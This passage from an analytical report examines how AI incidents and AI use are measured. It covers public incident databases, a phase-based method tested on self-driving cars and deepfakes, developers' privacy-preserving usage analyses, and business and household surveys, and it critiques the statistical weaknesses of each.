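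Diffuse harm, such as that from the biased credit-scoring model described earlier, rarely appears in either database. Sidhu and colleagues point out that developers and deployers may be unable to detect such harm, so it is left to the people affected to discover it, and they may have no reason to suspect anything. Atherton and McGregor therefore warn researchers not to assume that a sector or country with no records has had no incidents.

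Measuring shares instead of counts doesn't remove these distortions. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts AIM's entries into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and follows each theme's share of coverage. This shows where attention is moving, but a theme's share can fall even when its number of entries rises. For example, if entries on child safety rose from 100 out of 1,000 to 150 out of 2,000, their share would fall from 10 to 7.5 per cent.

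### Borrowing from public health

Epidemiologists also work with late and incomplete reports. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments could not measure infections precisely, so they sorted the situation into phases and matched their response to the phase. Abraham and colleagues propose doing the same for each type of AI incident. They define six phases:

| Phase | What it means |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has observed an incident, which may only mean that nobody has detected one |
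| Rare occurrence | Incidents appear sporadically, at a very low rate for the amount of use |
| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use, and no effective controls exist |
| Endemic and unmitigated | Incidents level off at a persistently high rate, and controls have not reduced them much |
| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue, but controls have lowered their rate and severity |
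| Rare and mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and mild, and controls work |

A government might only monitor a harm in the first two phases, but send investigators when it is expanding or endemic and unmitigated. A harm can also return to an earlier phase, for example if a safeguard stops working.

Before assigning a phase, the researchers try to correct the incident counts in three ways.

The first correction, which statisticians call nowcasting, adjusts for reporting delays. The researchers use old incidents to estimate how long reports usually take to arrive. If only a quarter of past incidents had been reported within a month, and the database has five incidents for last month, the best estimate of the eventual number is 20. The researchers never multiply a month's count by more than five, because an estimate that scaled up a handful of reports any further would be too unreliable.

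Next, they divide the number of incidents by exposure, so that growth in use doesn't look like growth in danger. For cars, they use miles driven autonomously. No such measure exists for deepfakes, so they use a substitute based on the popularity of deepfake software.

The third correction is for media attention. The researchers use the volume of Google searches for "deepfake" as a measure of publicity, estimate how closely incidents follow it, and look for changes that publicity doesn't explain. But a real wave of deepfakes also makes people search for the word, so this correction can remove some real harm from the estimate. The researchers made no such correction for cars because they considered publicity after a crash short-lived.

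A simple rule then assigns each month a phase by comparing its incidents with the long-run average and checking whether the last three months show a rise. If there is no rise, a month well above average is "endemic and unmitigated" and a month near the average is "endemic and mitigated". The rule uses no information about safeguards, so "mitigated" means only that the level is moderate. A harm could be labelled "mitigated" because few people had thought of committing it yet.

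### The test on self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are one of the few areas where a public database can be checked against an official record. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads to report every collision to its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days and their mileage every year, or face penalties. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with AIID's incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. They describe this period as 85 months, but the dates span only 74, so either the dates or the number is wrong.

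AIID recorded between zero and four incidents a month, while the DMV recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly numbers was 0.123, which means that one series accounts for about 1.5 per cent of the variation in the other. Shifting AIID by two months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

The phases matched no better. When the researchers applied their rule to each record separately, the two agreed in 15.3 per cent of months. Some agreement would occur by luck, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

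$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}} = \frac{0.153 - 0.097}{1 - 0.097} \approx 0.062$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. In whole months, the labels matched in 13 out of 85, and chance alone would have produced about eight.

Part of the mismatch comes from months without news coverage. AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, so those months were labelled "no evidenced occurrence" under the rule. No month received that label using the DMV data. An official who relied on AIID would have believed that no incidents had occurred on California's roads in more than half of the months.

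A search for dates when the pattern changed also found five in the DMV's data and three in AIID's, but only two dates matched. The DMV's changes in April 2020, December 2021 and August 2023 did not appear in AIID's data.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AIID because the two records cover different things. The DMV's file includes every collision involving a test vehicle in California, however minor. The AIID series includes incidents in other states, crashes of human-supervised Teslas and the Waze case. A sample limited to driverless cars in California might have matched better, though it would have contained even fewer incidents. The result shows that AIID's counts are a poor guide to collisions in California, but it doesn't show how much of the mismatch comes from press coverage and how much from the selection of cases.

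Abraham and colleagues then divided AIID's incidents by the miles driven in California from December 2020 to November 2024. They counted 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 per million miles. The rate fell by an estimated 0.023 per month, or about 1.1 over the four years. That would be a large improvement, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the true rate had not changed, random variation would produce a trend at least this strong about 27 per cent of the time. The researchers nevertheless write that the data reveal a declining rate and that growth in driving accounts for the incidents. The data are consistent with that reading, but also with no change in safety.

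The calculation also mixes incidents from several states with miles from one. Dividing the DMV's collisions by the DMV's miles would have measured harm per exposure more cleanly, and both figures were available for those four years.

### Deepfakes, where nobody can check the answer

The second case, deepfakes, has no equivalent of the DMV. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. The raw counts stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. After the corrections, they found a break in March 2022, about a year before the surge. They conclude that deepfakes then became endemic and remained so for 43 months.

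The results depend heavily on how the researchers measured exposure. They added up the stars that users of GitHub, a code-sharing website, had given to eight popular projects for swapping faces and cloning voices. They halved each star's weight every 24 months because tools become outdated. Stars are a weak measure of use, because a star doesn't show that anybody ran the software, and one person who did run it could make thousands of fakes. The total also leaves out commercial apps that publish no code. The researchers accept that their results describe reporting relative to the availability of tools, not the risk per use.

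Their signal is also easy to misread. It compares the incidents in each month with the number that their statistical model expects:

$$\text{signal} = \log\left(\frac{\text{observed incidents}}{\text{expected incidents}}\right)$$

The expected number of incidents depends on GitHub stars, Google searches and a curve over time that the researchers fitted to the same incidents. The signal is positive only when incidents exceed this expected number, which rises over time, so it can be near zero even when the number of victims is at a record high.

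The date and the permanence of the change both vary with the researchers' choices:

| Version of the analysis | Result |
|---|---|
| Main version, with three periods | Break in March 2022, and no recovery by September 2025 |
| Five periods instead of three | Sharpest rise in January 2023, and a return to near average in February 2025 |
| Stars lose half their weight in 6 or 12 months | Break in February 2022 |
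| Separate rerun with 24 months, as in the main version | Break in September 2021 |

All versions show a low early period and a higher later one, which is good evidence that something changed between late 2021 and early 2023. They don't support dating the change as precisely as March 2022. The study links that month to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but elsewhere it connects Roop with a viral explosion in 2023.

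The phase labels are even less stable. The six-phase rule classed the period after March 2022 as "endemic and mitigated", but the researchers changed this to "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any measure had reduced deepfakes overall. With five periods, the rule classed February to September 2025 as "rare and mitigated", which would badly misinform a minister, since those months averaged 13.2 incidents, more than any earlier period.

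The study's most hopeful finding rests on very few cases. The study reports that deepfake risk fell sharply after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020, and infers that platforms can suppress the problem where international declarations cannot. It compared the three months before and after the change. AIID was then recording about one deepfake incident every three or four months, so the presence or absence of a single news story could have produced the effect. The data also leave the forecasts for the following year uncertain, with three models predicting 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month.

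Abraham and colleagues answer that the change from a low to a high level survived every variation they tried, and call the signal robust enough to serve as a diagnostic input. But because all the variations used the same press-based incidents, they show only that the result doesn't depend on one setting, not that AIID's incidents follow the real number of deepfakes. In the one case where a check was possible, phases from the same database matched the official record barely better than chance. Without an outside benchmark, the deepfake result is a plausible hypothesis that researchers could test against banks' fraud losses or police records.

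### Whether experts can do better

Abraham and colleagues regard the self-driving test as proof that no model can determine phases from the AIID alone. They propose that panels of experts determine the phases instead, using both the incidents and their knowledge of the industry.

They demonstrate the idea on the same cars. They exclude Tesla's incidents, because a human was supervising, and the few cases outside California, which came from small trials. They assume that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that risk depends mainly on how far the cars drive. They identify three turning points in the remaining reports: an early collision by Waymo (Google's self-driving car project) in February 2016, Cruise's first recorded incident in California in June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after the accident in October 2023. They say the last two mark the period of greatest risk in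 the official data.

This is a sensible way to read the database, and it uses information that is lost in a count. However, the researchers did the reasoning themselves, without independent experts, so it was not a test of an expert panel. Their study had already analysed the DMV's figures, and nobody recorded predictions before seeing the answer. The match is also loose, because the nearest changes in the DMV's combined data came in December 2021 and August 2023, six months and two months before the events the researchers chose. Cruise's own collisions, though, did change at about the time it withdrew.

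The assumption about safety is a bigger problem. A government wants to know whether harm per mile is rising or falling, but the researchers assume in their demonstration that it isn't rising. They acknowledge that their reasoning identifies changes in how widely companies deployed cars, not changes in the underlying risk.

A proper test would take fairly few resources. Several experts would read AIID's entries up to a certain date, then name the phase and explain why, without access to the DMV's data. A second group would do the same without AIID. If both groups scored equally well against the official record, the experts' general knowledge would explain the scores, and the database would have added nothing.

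Such a test is needed in practice because expert declarations spread quickly. In the *AI Incident Roundup* of February 2026, Atherton wrote that "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Four days later, The Guardian reported in a headline that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale, attributing the finding to a "study". Abraham and colleagues cite the episode as a sign of public demand for clear judgements, but it also shows how easily people can mistake an editor's informed impression for a measurement.

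Sean McGregor, one of the study's researchers, also co-wrote AIID's editorial guide. His link to the database makes the study's negative assessment of its counts more credible, but makes the positive assessment of experts who read the database slightly less credible.

### What the databases are good for

Public databases are most useful for discovering new kinds of harm. One well-documented case is enough to show that a harm can happen, even if its frequency is unknown. AIM processes news within one to four days, so officials can use it to learn of a new kind of fraud abroad before it reaches their own country. False alarms matter less here, because officials can read the article before acting on it.

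Public incident databases also preserve detail. AIID keeps the full text of its sources and links incidents to what followed, such as recalls, court rulings and refunds. Readers can learn from the reports why Cruise's cars left the streets, which a count of its incidents would not explain. Sidhu and colleagues describe how researchers used language models to suggest, from such reports, chains of causes that investigators could then check.

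A list of confirmed incidents, without duplicates or hazards, gives a lower bound on harm. If an official confirms that 50 separate deepfake frauds took place in a country last year, there were at least 50. AIID records allegations, and AIM contains duplicates and hazards, so AIM's total of about 17,000 is not a minimum number of harms.

How far the lower bound falls below the true number of incidents varies by type of harm. The DMV had 793 collision reports, more than ten times AIID's 75 vehicle incidents, even though AIID covered a larger area. Where an official record exists, a government could match its cases one by one against the public database and calculate the share that appear there. A reporting rate calculated this way for car collisions would not apply to deepfakes or biased lending, which come to light in different ways.

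Officials who publish counts can avoid some of the errors described here by saving a dated copy of the database, since later merges and additions change past totals, and by leaving out recent months until most reports have arrived. They should not rank companies by incident count. Atherton and McGregor warn that a company may have a high count because it sells many products, or because editors have tagged its older cases more thoroughly.

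## Usage data held by AI developers

AI developers' logs record how many people use a system and much of what they use it for. Public incident databases don't record how many people used the system that failed. Developers publish a small part of their usage data, mostly as research on work and the economy.

### What a developer can see

When someone asks an AI agent to book a flight, the developer's log can show the account, the time, the model's version and the number of tokens the model read and wrote. It can also show the conversation and every tool call, meaning each request by the model to search the web, fill in a form or run a program. Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) announced traces, step-by-step records of this kind, for customers who build agents on the company's platform. These records would not show whether the traveller checked the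 booking before the agent paid for it.

How much the developer sees depends on how the customer accesses the model. Many businesses use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model.

| Route to the model | What the model's developer can see | Coverage in published studies |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer app, such as ChatGPT or Claude.ai | Accounts, conversations, tokens and agents' actions | Good |
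| Business access through the developer's own API | Requests, answers, tokens and tool calls, but often not who the end user is; some customers have agreements that the developer will keep no data | Partial |
| Resale through a cloud firm | Depends on the arrangement with the cloud firm, which handles the traffic | Absent from Anthropic's figures |
| Downloaded model on the user's own hardware | Nothing | None |

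A tutoring app could send the questions of 50,000 schoolchildren through a single API account, and the model's developer would see one business customer. Consumer accounts don't always correspond to individual people either. Anthropic has found networks of automated accounts working together and accounts whose owners were illicitly reselling access.

Tokens are easy to count, but they measure computation rather than the opportunity for harm. Anthropic (2026) compared token use across work conversations in the June edition of its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use its Claude models. Conversations about building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many. In a token total, one app-building conversation therefore counts about as much as 15 explanations. Conversations about pharmacists' tasks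 used about a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks. A wrong answer about a drug dose could do far more damage than an error in a spreadsheet, but it would add little to the token total.

### From transcripts to published totals

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic studies conversations without having analysts read them. The company now calls the system Anthropic Insights. Here is how it would handle an invented case, in which a father tells Claude that his daughter, who attends a village school that he names, has stopped eating:

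1. The system draws a random sample of conversations. Anthropic can sample conversations directly, or it can sample Claude's answers and keep one per conversation, which gives long conversations a better chance of selection.
2. A small model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other identifying details, so it might write "The user asked for advice about a child who refuses food". Ordinary software computes simple facts such as the number of messages.
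3. Another model converts each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts them into groups, or clusters.
4. The system deletes any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. If hardly anyone else had asked about a child's eating, the father's cluster would disappear here.
5. A larger model reads 50 answers from each remaining cluster, and 50 similar ones from outside it for contrast. It writes a title, such as "Advise parents on children's eating problems", and a two-sentence description.
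6. A model checks the descriptions for private information, and the system removes the clusters that fail.
7. The system arranges the clusters under broader headings and counts the conversations in each. An analyst might learn that children's eating problems make up 0.03 per cent of conversations, but could not open the father's.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that the measurement costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations, so a developer could easily afford to repeat it every week.

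Tamkin and colleagues tested the system's accuracy on 19,476 conversations that Claude had written on known topics in 15 languages. The system assigned 94 per cent of them to the correct heading out of 20. On a second set, about harmful topics, it assigned 84 per cent correctly. They attribute the lower accuracy partly to Claude's reluctance to write good examples. Staff also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96 per cent of the summaries accurate.

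These tests show that the system is good at identifying topics. A risk analyst usually needs to know harder things, such as whether the chatbot gave bad advice or the user was in distress. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the published accuracy figures don't apply to judgements of the model's behaviour or the user's emotions. Claude will find a problem in every conversation if researchers ask it to name one in each. Cluster descriptions tend to reflect the most worrying conversations in the cluster, and two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Anthropic therefore strongly advises against using clusters to measure how common a harm is, and recommends classifiers with fixed categories instead.

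Even a good classifier will overcount a rare harm. Suppose 100 conversations in 100,000 are harmful, and a classifier catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It will flag about 1,090 conversations, more than 90 per cent of them harmless. To correct the total, someone has to read some of the flagged conversations, which the privacy design is meant to avoid.

### The privacy risk that remains

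Tamkin and colleagues used a model to check a sample of 5,000 conversations for private information at each stage of the process. It detected some in about 10 per cent of the raw conversations, 1.5 per cent of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions.

No one tried to extract information in that test. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of the system that contained invented medical chats. They showed that an outsider who knew a few facts about a patient and planted conversations in the data could recover the patient's medical history in up to 65 per cent of cases. The model that checks for leaks missed major ones. The attack succeeded less often when the system analysed more conversations.

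In August 2026, Anthropic published the result of an outside audit in which specialists at Imperial College London had two weeks to identify users from finished clusters. They identified no one, but they did link one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to require many more users per cluster.

The audit and the attack are consistent because the auditors worked from finished data and could not plant conversations beforehand. Anthropic considers planting impractical because it announces the sampling period only after a study, and the planted conversations would have to be selected at random from a very large volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance, and that malicious users may already be able to insert millions of conversations.

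Random sampling also protects the intended victim, because a study that draws one conversation in 400 (an invented figure) is unlikely to include any particular conversation. The risk to one person from an occasional study therefore looks small, but it would grow if a developer analysed a much larger share of its traffic.

Some systems formally guarantee a mathematical limit on how much their output can reveal about any one person. Tamkin and colleagues found this difficult because their system publishes free text. A limit like this is much easier to guarantee for counts in fixed categories, which are mostly what a government needs for an indicator.

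### The Anthropic Economic Index

The January 2026 edition introduced five measures, which Anthropic (2026) calls "primitives": the user's and the AI's skills, task complexity, the AI's autonomy, its success, and whether the purpose is work, study or personal. The March edition used data from a single week in February. For the June edition, the latest as of mid-November, Anthropic sampled conversations continuously through the spring. That edition covered the Claude chatbot, Cowork (a product for longer tasks), the coding agent Claude Code, and API traffic that reaches Anthropic directly.

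Personal use made up about 35 per cent of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under 50 per cent at weekends. The most common outputs were explanations (17 per cent), documents and reports (15 per cent) and guidance (11 per cent).

The most useful measure for risk work is autonomy, which a model rates from 1 to 5 according to how much Claude decides for itself. Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork conversations. About two-thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more of the work on the same tasks, and the rest because they used Claude Code for different tasks. For blog posts, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt. If many writers switched to Claude Code, the number of messages would fall as the AI took over more of the work,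 and an official who used messages to measure exposure to agents' mistakes would wrongly conclude that exposure was shrinking.

The June edition also shows how quickly usage logs reflect outside events. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May, and they dropped sharply on 16 April. A developer could detect a wave of questions about a new scam just as fast. But outsiders didn't get the tax figures until late June.

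Anthropic linked usage data to a survey of about 9,700 Claude users. About 30 per cent of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4 per cent of US employees, and only 12 per cent were women. Some of this imbalance may come from who chose to answer.

### Comparison with OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) is a regularly updated dataset on ChatGPT. In *It's About Time*, Microsoft's Costa-Gomes and Spielman (2025) analysed 37.5 million conversations with the company's Copilot assistant, using automatic summaries of each one.

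| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Spring 2026 | July 2024 to September 2026 | January to September 2025 |
| Unit | Conversations and agent sessions | Messages | Conversations |
| Products | Chat, Cowork, Claude Code, direct API | ChatGPT on individual plans | Copilot on consumer accounts |
| Left out | API traffic through cloud firms | Enterprise accounts and the coding agent Codex | Enterprise and school accounts |
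| Main categories | Work, personal or coursework; output; autonomy | Work or non-work; topic; asking, doing or expressing | Topic; the user's intent |

The three companies' customers use AI quite differently. OpenAI's 2025 study found that about 70 per cent of consumer use was unrelated to work. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reported that the work share on consumer accounts declined steadily from July 2024 to December 2025. Claude's personal share is much lower even at weekends, although Anthropic counts coursework separately. According to GeekWire (2025), Copilot users at desktop computers mostly asked about work and technology during business hours, while those on phones asked about health at all times of day. A health ministry that looked only at Claude could easily underestimate how many people seek medical advice from chatbots.

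Nobody can combine these figures into a national total, because the datasets count use in different units, cover different periods and exclude different data. The blog post that took 13 rounds, for example, would count once in Anthropic's data and at least 13 times in a count of users' messages. Someone who uses both ChatGPT and Copilot also appears in two datasets.

Averaging the percentages doesn't work either, because the companies differ in size. Suppose health questions make up 20 per cent of conversations at a company that handles 10 million a month, and 5 per cent at a company that handles 90 million. The simple average is 12.5 per cent, but the true share is 6.5 per cent. An analyst needs each company's total to calculate the true share, and these studies mostly report shares. OpenAI's world map ranks countries by messages per person without giving the number of messages, so a statistical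 office can't use it as a denominator.

Tracking workplace use requires separate data. Collab365 Spaces' *Study of millions of Copilot Chat sessions shows how people really use workplace AI* describes a study that provides such data, but cautions that the number of sessions doesn't show whether people's drafts improved or their review work decreased.

### How developers detect and report misuse

Developers also publish reports on people who misused their systems, based on evidence from the same logs. When Anthropic uses its analysis tool to look for abuse, it removes the minimum cluster sizes and skips the final privacy check. A small number of authorised staff can trace a suspicious cluster to individual accounts, read the flagged conversations and ban the users.

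In one case, the tool grouped requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic from many accounts. Staff found that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and removed them. A search of individual conversations would have missed the operation because no single conversation broke the rules.

A company's count of misuse depends on how hard it looks and how well its tools work. Tamkin and colleagues compared Anthropic's automatic safety classifiers with a second model's ratings of how concerning conversations were. The two broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 across clusters. But the classifiers flagged only 31 per cent of the conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They also wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. If engineers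 improved the classifiers so that they flagged 62 per cent of the role-play cluster, the count for that cluster would double even if users' behaviour stayed the same.

The amount of misuse a developer records also depends on its usage rules. Anthropic prohibited political campaigning with Claude, and most of the election-related activity it removed before the 2024 US elections was ordinary campaign work, such as writing campaign material. A developer that allowed campaigning would have recorded far less "election misuse" from the same users.

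A rate from a random sample is better than a count of banned accounts, because the company examines a known number of conversations. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives such a rate, from an analysis of 250,000 conversations in one week. About 0.51 per cent of US conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002 per cent, or about five in a sample of 250,000, broke the company's election rules. With so few, the true rate could plausibly be a third of the estimate or more than double it, so a change from five to eight the following year would be weak evidence of a real increase. To track such rare violations, a developer would need a much larger sample, and the same rules and classifier each time.

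Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. A low rate of detected misuse is therefore weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe.

### Measures that a risk assessment still lacks

Usage logs provide faster and more detailed information than any survey, but the companies that hold them have an interest in what the public learns. Tamkin and colleagues mention that a firm might withhold data because competitors could learn about its customers. A company can also avoid questions with embarrassing answers.

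Anthropic has tried to reduce this problem through a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR chose their own questions and each received results from about 250,000 conversations (Anthropic, 2026). The company could review their work only for privacy, safety, confidential information and accuracy. It withheld or edited less than 5 per cent of the categories in each study, except that it removed all the results for one question because it suspected faulty wording had made them misleading. The pilot was unusually open, but Anthropic's staff had the final say over what to share, and the researchers could not check the results against the conversations.

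Most published research addresses economic questions. Important exceptions include OpenAI's estimates of how many conversations involve suicidal thoughts and Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026). In Anthropic's study of about 2,000 users, wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how people approached AI than to how much they used Claude. The study doesn't establish that AI use caused the differences in wellbeing, but it suggests that hours of use may be a weak measure of exposure to psychological harm.

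For agents, however, hours would be valuable, but none of the three usage studies compared above reports them. Anthropic has measured them internally. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. A developer that published agent hours for its customers would need to decide whether an agent waiting for a reply counts as working. Counts of consequential actions, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, would be more useful than hours, and developers could get them from traces.

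Data on children are also poor. OpenAI breaks down ChatGPT use by age, but only for users who stated their age, and a 12-year-old can claim to be 18. A child may also use a parent's account or an app that reaches the model through an API. The number of self-declared minors is therefore too low, and a ministry that divided reported harms to children by it would overstate the risk per child.

The Stanford group came closest to measuring high-stakes use. It found that in more than half of Claude conversations, people delegated tasks that affect others or are hard to undo, most often when they wanted professional guidance on matters such as law or finance. But that definition is broad enough to include an email to a client, and Claude itself classified the conversations. The data also come from one period in April and May 2026, so they can't show a trend. Risk assessors would need repeated measurements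 of narrower categories, such as drug doses, loan decisions and court filings. They would also need to know whether a qualified person checked the AI's answer before anyone acted on it. The hospital, bank or law firm may know this, but the developer usually can't see it.

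## Measuring AI use with surveys, registers and logs

A developer can count the conversations on its own service, but it cannot track how the same people use rival services, downloaded models or older kinds of AI. Governments and researchers can measure some of this use by surveying people and businesses, requiring public bodies to disclose their AI systems, looking for traces of AI in published text, or having hospitals and other organisations log each use.

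### Business and household surveys

The US Census Bureau surveys American businesses about AI every two weeks. It divides its sample of 1.2 million employers into panels of about 200,000, so each business receives the questionnaire roughly every 12 weeks. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, counted about 20,000 responses per round in late 2025, or one for every ten businesses contacted. Of those who responded, 10 to 11 per cent didn't know whether their firm used AI.

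In the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25.0 per cent of businesses used AI, according to Census figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Use varies by sector. In early May, it was 39.7 per cent in the information sector and about 14 per cent in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

Businesses can't report what people do at home, so researchers also survey individuals. The Real-Time Population Survey has covered generative AI every quarter since August 2024. In November 2025, about 41 per cent of the US workforce used generative AI for work and about 50 per cent of the population used it for other purposes.

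In Europe, central banks have helped survey company executives. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*, and found that 69 per cent of firms used AI. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, surveys businesses about AI once a year but excludes those with fewer than ten employees. Most American firms are smaller than that, so Eurostat's results are not directly comparable with the Census Bureau's.

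Payment records are another way to measure business use of AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses data from Ramp, a company that manages business expenses and whose customers are not typical businesses. It reports that more than half of "all businesses" paid for an AI product in September 2026, compared with a Census figure of about 24 per cent for the same month.

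| Measure | Unit | Frequency | Coverage | Main source of error | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census business survey | Business | Every two weeks | US employers | Low response, changes in wording | 25.0% (to 1 November 2026) |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individual | Quarterly | US population | Small sample | 41% at work, 50% elsewhere (November 2025) |
| US executive survey | Business, weighted by employees | AI questions asked once | US firms | Small sample, pressure on executives to report AI use | 78% (November 2025) |
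| Ramp's records | Business that pays for AI | Monthly | Ramp's customers | Unrepresentative customers, no free use | Over 50% (September 2026) |

### How the wording changes the answer

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". It then changed the question to cover "any of its business functions", so a factory that used a chatbot only to draft emails could now answer yes. Goldschlag notes in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* that the share of firms using AI rose from 10 to 17 per cent. An analyst who joined the two series would see a 70 per cent rise that came mostly from the new question.

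The change in wording also affected comparisons between industries. Allen's figures imply that the share of firms reporting AI use rose from about 23 to 33 per cent in professional services and from about 5 to 12 per cent in manufacturing. Professional services firms were therefore almost five times as likely as manufacturers to report AI use under the old wording, but less than three times as likely under the new one.

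On 19 October 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau changed the question again to comply with an executive order. The new wording refers to "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*).

This change seems to have had little effect. The last round with the old wording gave 24.6 per cent, and the next two gave 24.2 and 25.0 per cent. The share had been growing by about half a point per round since July, and at that rate it would have reached about 25.1 and then 25.6 per cent. The shortfall may be due to the new wording or to chance, since the share fell by 1.4 points between two rounds in early 2026 when the wording stayed the same. A statistical office can avoid this uncertainty by giving half its sample the old question for a few rounds.

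### How the unit changes the answer

Around the end of 2025, all of these figures described AI use in the American economy:

| Unit | Share |
|---|---|
| Businesses that used AI in the last two weeks | 18% |
| The same businesses, weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| Workers who used generative AI for work | 41% |
| Workers who used it for work every day | 12% |
| Workers whose employer used any AI technology, according to executives | 78% |
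| Businesses that used AI to replace some of their workers' tasks | About 2% |

Weighting matters because large firms use AI more than small ones and employ most workers. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 per cent of American businesses but provide 56 per cent of jobs.

Allen thinks the surveys disagree probably mainly because their units and samples differ. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), weighting raises the Census figure from 18 to 32 per cent. This is still 46 points below the executives' figure, which suggests that weighting explains only part of the gap. Part of the remaining gap arises because the executive survey also asked about technologies such as robotics and autonomous vehicles. Its figure for large language models alone was 54 per cent.

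Goldschlag reports that estimates of the share of businesses using AI in 2025 ranged from 9 to 78 per cent. The highest estimate comes from a survey of executives and is weighted by employment, which gives larger businesses more weight. The range therefore overstates how much the survey estimates differ for the typical business.

The last row of the table comes from the Census Bureau's additional questions about tasks. About 10 per cent of the firms that used AI, or roughly 2 per cent of all firms, used it to replace tasks, and most of them said it replaced only a small number. A government worried about AI working without a person involved would learn more from how many firms replaced tasks with AI than from how many used it (18 per cent).

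Yes-or-no questions also miss increased use by existing users. Suppose 20 out of 100 firms use AI, and each goes from 50 to 5,000 requests a day. The survey result stays at 20 per cent while exposure grows a hundredfold. An analyst who divided harms by the number of AI-using firms could conclude that AI had become more dangerous even if the risk per request had fallen.

### Proposals for better figures

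Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organisation, proposed eleven improvements in June 2026. Three would add AI questions to existing federal surveys:

- The Census Bureau would include AI questions every year in its Annual Business Survey, which goes to between 300,000 and 850,000 businesses and has room for detailed questions, but takes about two years to produce results. It would also run detailed AI supplements to the two-week survey more often.
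- The monthly survey of job openings and layoffs would ask whether firms use AI, and perhaps how many hires and layoffs it caused.
- The Current Population Survey, which covers more than 65,000 households a month, would ask people about AI at work and at home.

Three more proposals would link firms' survey answers to employment records, arrange data sharing with AI developers and standardise the developers' usage figures. The other five concern jobs, graduates, new companies and access for researchers.

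The household questions would be the most useful for risk assessment because they would cover private use and small groups. A group with 1 per cent of the population would have only about 50 people in a sample of 5,000, but several hundred in the Current Population Survey. The proposals are designed to measure economic effects, so they don't include questions about harm. If the government added a question about harm, it could estimate harm and exposure from the same respondents.

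Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes a Generative AI Intensity Index to measure how heavily people use AI. Providers would convert text, images and other output into a common unit, the "Normalized Token Equivalent", and report totals by industry and region. Statisticians would combine these totals with surveys, much as economists update a growth forecast when new data arrive. NIST could set the technical standards.

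The index would be a reasonable measure of economic activity but a poor denominator for most harms. It would capture the hundredfold increase in the example above, but like any token total it would measure computation rather than the opportunity for harm. It would also miss the use of downloaded models. Goldschlag doubts that AI companies know enough about their customers to assign usage to industries, and suggests that statistical agencies could help.

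### Registers of government use

Australia requires most of its central government agencies to publish a statement on how they use AI. Defence and intelligence agencies are exempt. In November 2025, Pan, Gong and colleagues searched the websites of 173 agencies for these statements (*The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, 2026). They found 101, so 42 per cent of the agencies appeared to have none. They may have missed a few, because they accepted only documents with a clear title.

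The statements cover rules more than AI use. All 101 discuss compliance with regulations, but only 41 per cent define AI and 74 per cent discuss its effect on the public. The median statement is about 500 words long. Many agencies list the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot as a main use. Agencies that handle welfare claims stress that people make the final decisions, but generally don't explain how staff review the AI's work or how often they overrule it.

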